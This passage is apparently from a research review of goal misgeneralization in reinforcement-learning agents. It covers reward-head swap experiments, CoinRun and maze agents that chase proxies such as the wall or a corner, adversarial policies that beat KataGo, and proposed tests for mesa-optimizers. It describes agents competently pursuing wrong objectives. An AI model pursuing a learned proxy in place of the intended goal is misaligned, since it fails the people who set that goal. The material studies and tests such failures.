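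In these studies, as in the work of Hamrick and colleagues, perfect predictions can leave most failures in place. The results also give a reason for caution when judging an agent's objective from its behaviour. Even if the objective describes the goal correctly, a planner may miss the goal because it did not look far enough ahead or scored the wrong moment. Changing how the code scored plans had a large effect on these planners' behaviour, as one would expect when no policy network stands between the score and the action.

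### Changing the reward in part of the environment

If the learned reward drives behaviour, changing it should change what the agent does. The closest experiments on MuZero and Dreamer change the environment reward and let training update the reward head.

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed a test with two goals. At first the agent gets 4 for reaching the first goal, T1, and 2 for reaching the other, T2, so from most places it should go to T1. The reward for T1 then drops to 1. The agent trains on the new reward, but only from starting points close to T1 that it can't leave without ending the episode. If it plans with its updated knowledge, it should now head for T2 from everywhere else, although it hasn't been there recently.

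One experiment tested MuZero on a version of MountainCar. To measure how slowly an agent adapted to the new reward, the experimenters let it resume training in the whole environment and counted the training steps, weighted by the share of test episodes in which it failed to reach T2. An ideal planner would score 0. MuZero scored about 2,240 with its best settings and up to 6,120 with others, compared with 7,300 for a model-free agent. MuZero therefore adapted faster than the model-free agent, but not immediately.

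*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) attributes this partly to MuZero's value head. MuZero trains its values only on states it has visited, so after the change the value head can still reflect the old reward in other states. A search that stops before it reaches a goal then uses the old values, even if the reward head is up to date.

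Wan and colleagues also tested DreamerV2 and PlaNet on a simulated arm with two targets, T1 and T2. Neither agent adapted when the rewards changed. Maps of the learned reward showed that if the agents kept their old experience, the reward head continued to learn from outdated rewards and overestimated T1. If the researchers cleared the old experience, the prediction for T1 became correct, but the reward head forgot the rewards everywhere else, including T2. The agents failed because their learned reward was wrong, which doesn't show that they ignored it. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) again found that the regular versions of PlaNet and Dreamer failed this kind of test.

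Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, corrected the learned reward by changing which experience the agents forgot. When the arm returned to a part of the environment, the program discarded the oldest rewards recorded nearby and kept those from elsewhere. DreamerV2's predicted reward for T1 then fell to about 1, the correct value, but stayed at about 2.5 with ordinary storage. Since the reward for T2 was 2, an agent that predicted 2.5 for T1 should still prefer T1, and one that predicted 1 should switch to T2. The agents with the corrected reward did switch and behaved nearly optimally, as did PlaNet agents with the same change.

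This is the best evidence here that Dreamer's behaviour follows its learned reward. But the new storage also changed which recorded sequences the rest of the world model learned from, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward head. DreamerV2 also kept training its actor in imagination, so the result doesn't show what an actor would do once its training had stopped.

*Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2024) tested an agent that, when it acts, plans by generating possible action sequences and scoring them. The researchers added a new reward function to the score without retraining the agent. The paper presents easy adaptation to new rewards as a main advantage of planning, but warns that if the new task is very different from the old one, the agent may not propose any good sequences. A policy network limits MuZero's search in the same way.

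### Swapping the reward head

None of these experiments edits only the trained reward head of MuZero or Dreamer. To run such a test, researchers would put a trained agent in an environment with two recognizable goals, freeze all the agent's weights, swap the rewards that the head predicts for the two goals, and see which goal the agent goes to.

In an agent with a value head, the result should depend on how far ahead the agent plans. For example, in the corridor with three squares, the episode ends at either the door on the right or the red crate on the left. The agent learned a reward of 1 for the door and 0 for the crate, and the researchers swap these two rewards. The value head still gives squares 1, 2 and 3 values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a planner that looks one step ahead scores its moves as follows.

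| Agent's position | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 2 | 0.9 · 0.81 = 0.729 | 0.9 · 1 = 0.9 | Right |
| Square 3 | 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81 | 0, the new reward for the door | Left |

The agent moves back and forth between squares 2 and 3 forever, because its value head makes it move towards the door and its reward head makes it turn back when it gets there. With a planner that looks two steps ahead, the agent's search from square 2 includes the crate. Going left twice scores 0.9 · 1 = 0.9, more than any other plan, so the agent goes to the crate.

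Wan and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a simple agent that updated the value of only its current square. After the reward changed, the agent mostly wandered back and forth and reached neither goal. If an agent behaves aimlessly after a reward swap, the cause could therefore be that two of its parts have different objectives, rather than that the reward head has no influence.

The designs suggest these results for a swap:

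| Agent | Right after the swap | If the other parts keep training and the swapped head stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | Goes to the new goal if it is within planning range | Little further change, since no value head or policy network holds the old reward |
| TD-MPC2 | Responds to the new reward within the next three steps, but to the old values beyond them | The value head keeps the old objective, because it learns from observed rewards |
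| MuZero, Atari | May change, if the policy network lets the search reach the new goal | Mixed; the policy network copies the new search results, but the value head learns partly from observed rewards |
| DreamerV3 | No change, because the actor doesn't use the reward head | The actor moves towards the new goal, although the critic still learns a little from observed rewards |
| Dreamer 4 | No change, for the same reason | The policy moves towards the new goal, but the penalty for leaving the imitation policy holds it back |

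TD-MPC2 would be a convenient subject because it relies heavily on its model when it acts. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) reports that TD-MPC2 predicts about 9,200 latent states per action. But TD-MPC2 plans only a few steps ahead, so researchers would have to start it close to the goals or swap the value head's estimates as well. PlaNet would give the clearest result, since its reward head is the only learned part that scores plans.

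If an agent doesn't go to the new goal, the cause may be an inaccurate world model. The swap sends the planner towards actions that the agent seldom took in training, which is where He and colleagues found MuZero's model least accurate. Accurate reward predictions wouldn't rule this out, because *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that a model can fit rewards well and still mispredict what happens when a planner changes the actions. Researchers should therefore repeat the swap, using the true simulator to generate the next states and the agent's own encoder and reward head to score them.

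The reverse experiment updates the predictions but not the reward head. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) did this after changing how the environment responded to actions. In its examples, the outdated model predicted a higher return for the worse of two plans. Retraining only the next-state predictor corrected the ranking, so the wrong choice came from the predictions, not the learned reward.

For Dreamer, the most informative comparison would be to swap the reward head of Spieler and Behnke's agent, then run the same trained networks with the added planner on and off. The agent should act as before when the planner is off and shift towards the new goal when it is on, though perhaps not far, because the planner only adjusts what the actor proposes.

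## Tests in environments that separate the rewarded goal from its proxies

Swapping the reward head can show whether an agent follows its learned reward, but not whether it learned the right reward. To test that, researchers train an agent in environments where the rewarded goal always coincides with some other feature, then test it in environments where it doesn't. The maze with red doors was an imaginary test of this kind. Nearly all real tests have used model-free agents.

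### Agents that run past the coin

The best-known test uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and everything else gives 0. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. They used PPO, a model-free method that trains a policy network (the actor) using a value head (the critic). When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

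An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the share of coins it collects means little without a baseline. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment, and its agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better because it died or got stuck less often.

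Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in mazes. Agents that had always found a piece of cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, agents earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The agents trained with twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Some tried to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

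It is hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. One of these agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that it had learned colour rather than shape. But *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that over 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of this maze detected the goal through one arbitrary colour channel of the image. Retraining with a different random seed could change their preference.

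Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach one object, or first one object and then another, and offered them pairs of objects in 276 new environments. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, and for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, they could use the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often.

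Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second goal's new feature much less. This fits Byrnes's candy example, where later predictors don't displace the first good predictor of a reward. Training order might affect a reward head in the same way, but Brown and Young studied only model-free agents.

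### The actor and the critic learned different proxies

Langosco and colleagues also looked at the two parts of the CoinRun agent separately. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The critic predicted a much higher value at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic had learned to value something like reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

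This matters for planning agents because they have even more learned parts. If two networks trained together on the same rewards can learn different proxies, a reward head, value head and policy network might learn three different ones, and checking one wouldn't show what the others had learned.

As Langosco and colleagues point out, these experiments don't show mesa-optimization, because an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal without containing a search. To distinguish pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence, they test whether a path is better explained by an agent pursuing some reward or by a "device" that just reacts to what is in front of it. They tried this on artificial paths in a grid, measuring fit by negative log-probability, where lower is better. A path to the wrong goal scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device. A path that wandered because of incompetence scored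 72 as an agent and 69 as a device. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### How much variety is enough

Training on more varied levels helps. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The problem was harder to fix in the cheese maze, where agents still used location as a proxy until the cheese could appear in quite a large part of the maze.

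*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) showed that including a few levels in training that separate the goal from the proxy does not always prevent goal misgeneralization. In the paper's versions of the cheese maze and of keys and chests, ordinary training led to misgeneralization unless about 10% of the levels separated the two. In a third environment, where the proxy was a dish that the cheese usually lay on, about 1% was enough.

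They attribute this to ordinary training maximizing average return. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in only 1% of the levels. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training can end with any policy whose average return is within 0.02 of the best, it can end with this one, even if the agent fails in every level where the cheese is somewhere else.

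Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimizing *regret* instead, the amount by which an agent's return falls short of the best possible return in the same level. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. For the agent that goes to the corner, the adversary would pick mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the average loss could rise from 0.01 to nearly 1. They prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels.

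In practice, the adversary has to find those levels. The strongest version of the method edited existing levels to make new ones and calculated regret exactly. It prevented the problem in all three environments, even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the goal from the proxy. When it estimated regret from the best return achieved so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests environment. If the training levels never separated the goal from the proxy, the method succeeded only when its edits could create levels that did. It also needs correct rewards in the unusual levels, which the environment's code can supply.

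A reward head trained by regression has a similar weakness, because its loss is also an average. If it predicts a reward for the wall instead of the coin, and 1% of the levels put them in different places, its average loss is only a hundredth of its loss on those levels. More training should still reduce the error, but those levels contribute little to the gradient.

### When better predictions make things worse

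If a planning agent's reward head is biased, a better world model can increase goal misgeneralization, as Ngo and colleagues pointed out. For example, suppose an agent comes to a fork with a blue door at the end of one branch and a red crate at the end of the other. Its world model correctly predicts which branch leads where with probability q, and otherwise swaps the two. The environment rewards only reaching the door.

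| Learned reward | Reaches the door if q = 0.6 | Reaches the door if q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a door | 60% | 95% |
| 1 for something red | 40% | 5% |

The second agent does better with the worse world model because prediction errors sometimes lead it to the door, whereas with better predictions it reliably reaches the crate. This effect depends on how the reward head is biased. If the reward head overrates only states that the world model predicts by mistake, like Talvitie's garbled explosion, better predictions would remove those states from the agent's plans and improve its behaviour.

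Replacing the learned world model with the true simulator would therefore help to show which part is at fault. An agent with wrong predictions should now go to the rewarded goal, while one with a wrong reward model should go to the proxy even more reliably. An ordinary network has no separate world model to replace, so the two faults are harder to tell apart. The forum post *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes changing one channel inside a maze agent, which raised the share of mazes where it found the cheese from 40% to 52%. That result alone doesn't show whether the change affected the agent's goal or its perception of where the cheese was.

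Even explicit parts of an agent can mix goals with capabilities. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose a target to reach and use a separate estimator to evaluate it. The estimator can reject bad targets, which reduces goal misgeneralization, but this requires estimating whether and how the agent could reach them, which depends on its capabilities. A value head also mixes the two, since it combines how good an outcome is with how likely the agent is to bring it about.

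### KataGo: wrong goal or wrong belief?

Go programs are a good place to try to distinguish the rewarded goal from its proxies, because the rules and the final score are exact and only the evaluation of unfinished games is learned. The open-source program KataGo trains and searches much as AlphaZero does, and its value head predicts whether it will win.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to exploit KataGo. The opponents played against a frozen copy of it and could query its network during their own search, but they couldn't see its weights. The first opponent won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed too, which ended the game. KataGo seemed to control most of the board, but under the exact scoring rules it got no points for territory that still contained enemy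 stones.

Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hard-coded rule about passing and trained a second opponent, which lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. This *cyclic attack* won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Yet the opponent lost to amateurs.

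The evidence on the cyclic attack mostly points to a wrong belief. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that KataGo has many chances to save its group but remains confident. If KataGo were pursuing something other than winning, its value head might still correctly predict that the game was going badly, but here the prediction is wrong. Longer searches also make the attack less successful, as one would expect if the search sometimes finds the capture that the value head missed.

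KataGo's opponents also had to lure it into these positions. A program that valued ring-shaped groups for their own sake should build them even when they don't help it win. Neither this study nor the later one on defences describes KataGo doing so. A direct test would be to give KataGo a choice between two equally good moves, one of which forms a ring, and check whether it prefers that move.

It is less clear why the passing trick works. Human players would normally agree to remove the stray stones before counting, and KataGo would then have won. Its network may have learned to aim for a win by human conventions, even though it trained under the exact rules, or it may have misjudged positions that rarely came up in self-play. Testing the value head on many finished boards where the two scoring methods disagree would help distinguish these explanations.

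### Defences that stop only the known attacks

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses for KataGo, and new opponents beat all of them.

The first defense, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of training games from positions with ring-shaped groups. The resulting program defended well against the original opponent. But a retrained opponent won 56% of games with another cyclic attack, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another opponent found a completely different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing.

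The second defence alternated for nine rounds between training an opponent and training KataGo to beat it. With a moderate amount of search, KataGo usually beat the opponents it had already trained against. But a new opponent, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defended KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, another kind of image-processing network, and cyclic attacks beat the new version too. They conclude that these programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn. The value heads of Go programs therefore seem to lack some concepts. By contrast, Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts, including king safety.

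These results suggest that training a learned reward on its worst errors may not correct it. KataGo learned to handle the examples it was shown, but it still lost to small variations that humans barely notice. A fair test of a corrected reward head would need a new search for errors, because the old examples could make the head look much better than it is.

### Two tests that nobody seems to have run

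In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Hubinger proposes retraining a planning agent on the inputs where its learned reward is most wrong, which would apply this kind of training to the learned reward itself. Comparisons before and after retraining should preferably use a distance measure that ignores harmless differences.

The adversary in this experiment searches for errors in reward predictions, whereas the one in the minimax-regret study searches for poor behaviour. Searching for the largest reward errors might turn up mostly situations that the agent would never plan to reach, while searching for regret would miss a wrong reward that happens to lead to good behaviour. Using both adversaries would give a more complete check.

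Hubinger also suggests letting the adversary produce internal activations instead of real inputs. This would make the search easier but, as with some imagined states, there might be no environment reward to compare.

The second test came up in a forum exchange about the cheese maze. Alex Turner had studied one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which found the cheese in about 69% of test mazes after training with it somewhere in a five-by-five area at the top right. Max H, who writes about AI alignment, predicted that DreamerV3 would do better after the same training. He offered even odds that it would reach the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% probability) for more than 99%. Turner gave no numerical odds, but expected to be somewhat surprised by a result above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%.

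Max H reasoned that Dreamer's developers had worked hard to build a method that reliably produces reward-maximizing behaviour. Turner expected DreamerV3 to learn faster but still to produce a policy network that sometimes missed the cheese. He said the case would be substantially different if the agent planned at the moment of acting, which DreamerV3 doesn't do.

Another reason to expect DreamerV3 to do well in this maze is that the cheese moved around within the five-by-five area during training, so a reward head that predicted a reward for the corner itself would often have been wrong. In CoinRun, the coin is always next to the wall, so training wouldn't correct a reward head that predicted a reward for reaching the wall. Success in the maze would therefore be weak evidence about what happens when the training data fit both goals equally well.

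Nobody appears to have published the results of either test, although Max H offered a small bounty for running the DreamerV3 one. The closest work to the first half of Hubinger's experiment is *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), which trained reward functions by regression and examined which pixels affected their output. One function closely matched the true reward on data like its training data, but it had learned a different rule and gave very different values in a changed environment.

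Adding a second goal block distorted the learned reward, but an agent trained on that reward still behaved well. In an environment with an object that destroyed the goal, the learned reward would have led the agent to that object, giving a return of 0.

### A CoinRun test for planning agents

Researchers could use CoinRun to study the learned reward and the behaviour together. They would train MuZero or DreamerV3 with the coin always next to the end wall, then freeze the agent and move the coin. Several learned rewards would fit the training data, all of which predict 10 when the agent reaches the coin at the wall.

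| Learned reward | Prediction at the coin, away from the wall | Prediction at the wall, without the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for the coin | 10 | 0 |
| 10 for the wall | 0 | 10 |
| 5 for each | 5 | 5 |
| 10 only for both together | 0 | 0 |

To take these readings, the researchers would place the agent one step away from the coin or the wall in the simulator, let it take that step, and record the predicted reward. They should first check that the reward head predicts about 10 for a coin in its usual place. Otherwise, a low prediction for a moved coin could be one of the missed rewards that Lee and colleagues found in DreamerV3. Adding up the predictions over a few steps would allow for small errors in when the reward is predicted.

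The researchers would then let the agent play. The moved coin should lie behind the starting point or on a ledge away from the usual route, because an agent that only runs right would otherwise often collect it by accident. If the reward head clearly favours either the coin or the wall, there are four possible outcomes.

| Reward head favours | Agent goes to | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
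| Coin | Coin | The agent learned the intended goal, at least for these levels |
| Wall | Wall | The agent learned the wrong reward and pursues it competently |
| Coin | Wall | The learned reward is right, but another part leads the agent to the wall |
| Wall | Coin | The learned reward is wrong, but doesn't control the agent's behaviour here |

**The reward head favours the coin and the agent goes to it.** This is the desired result, but the reward head might still be responding to something other than the coin itself, such as any round, yellow object. Repeating the test with a coin of another colour and with a different yellow object would help rule this out.

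**The reward head favours the wall and the agent goes there.** This case is the closest match to the mesa-optimizer that researchers worry about, because the agent plans competently towards a wrong objective that they can identify. To confirm that the reward head is responsible, they could swap the two rewards, as in the reward-swap test. If MuZero still goes to the wall, its value head or policy network has probably also learned to favour the wall, as Langosco and colleagues' critic did.

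**The reward head assigns more reward to the coin than to the wall, but the agent goes to the wall.** Someone who watched only the behaviour would wrongly conclude that the agent had learned the wrong reward. In MuZero, the value head could be the cause. Suppose the coin is 12 steps to the left and the wall is 30 steps to the right. The search looks five steps ahead, so it reaches neither, and the value head gives a position n steps from the wall a value of 10 · 0.99ⁿ.

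- Five steps to the right lead to a value of 10 · 0.99²⁵, which is worth 10 · 0.99³⁰ ≈ 7.40 after discounting.
- Five steps to the left lead to a value of 10 · 0.99³⁵, which is worth 10 · 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 6.69 after discounting.

The agent goes right. If it started three steps from the coin, the search would find the reward itself, worth 10 · 0.99² ≈ 9.80, and the agent would turn left. Researchers should start the agent at several distances from the coin. If it takes the coin only when it starts nearby, the value head is the likely cause.

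In DreamerV3, this outcome could arise because the actor trained only in imagined levels with the coin at the wall. The researchers could keep the reward head frozen and continue training the actor in imagination, starting from recorded situations in the new levels. If the world model can represent a moved coin, the actor should learn to go to it without any new rewards from the environment.

Armstrong and colleagues did something similar with a model-free agent. They used their company's proprietary method to collect images from 50 new levels, without rewards, and produce two possible reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by looking at an example of each. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent trained on the average of the two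 rewards. A correct learned reward can improve behaviour in new levels, although this agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of them.

**The reward head favours the wall but the agent goes to the coin.** This agent would pass an ordinary behavioural test. It might go to the coin because its policy network or value head learned to seek the coin, or because the wall lies beyond the range of its search. But a longer search in MuZero or more imagination training in DreamerV3 would give the wrong reward more influence, which could change the behaviour. Trying both would show whether the good behaviour is stable.

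The most likely outcome is hard to predict. The critic's preference for the wall suggests that a reward head might learn the same preference. But a critic has to predict rewards many steps ahead, and the approaching wall helps it estimate how far away the reward is. A reward head has to predict the exact step on which the agent touches the coin, which may make the coin a better cue. Running the test on many agents with different random seeds would show which effect is stronger, and whether the result depends on the seed, as it did for colour and shape.
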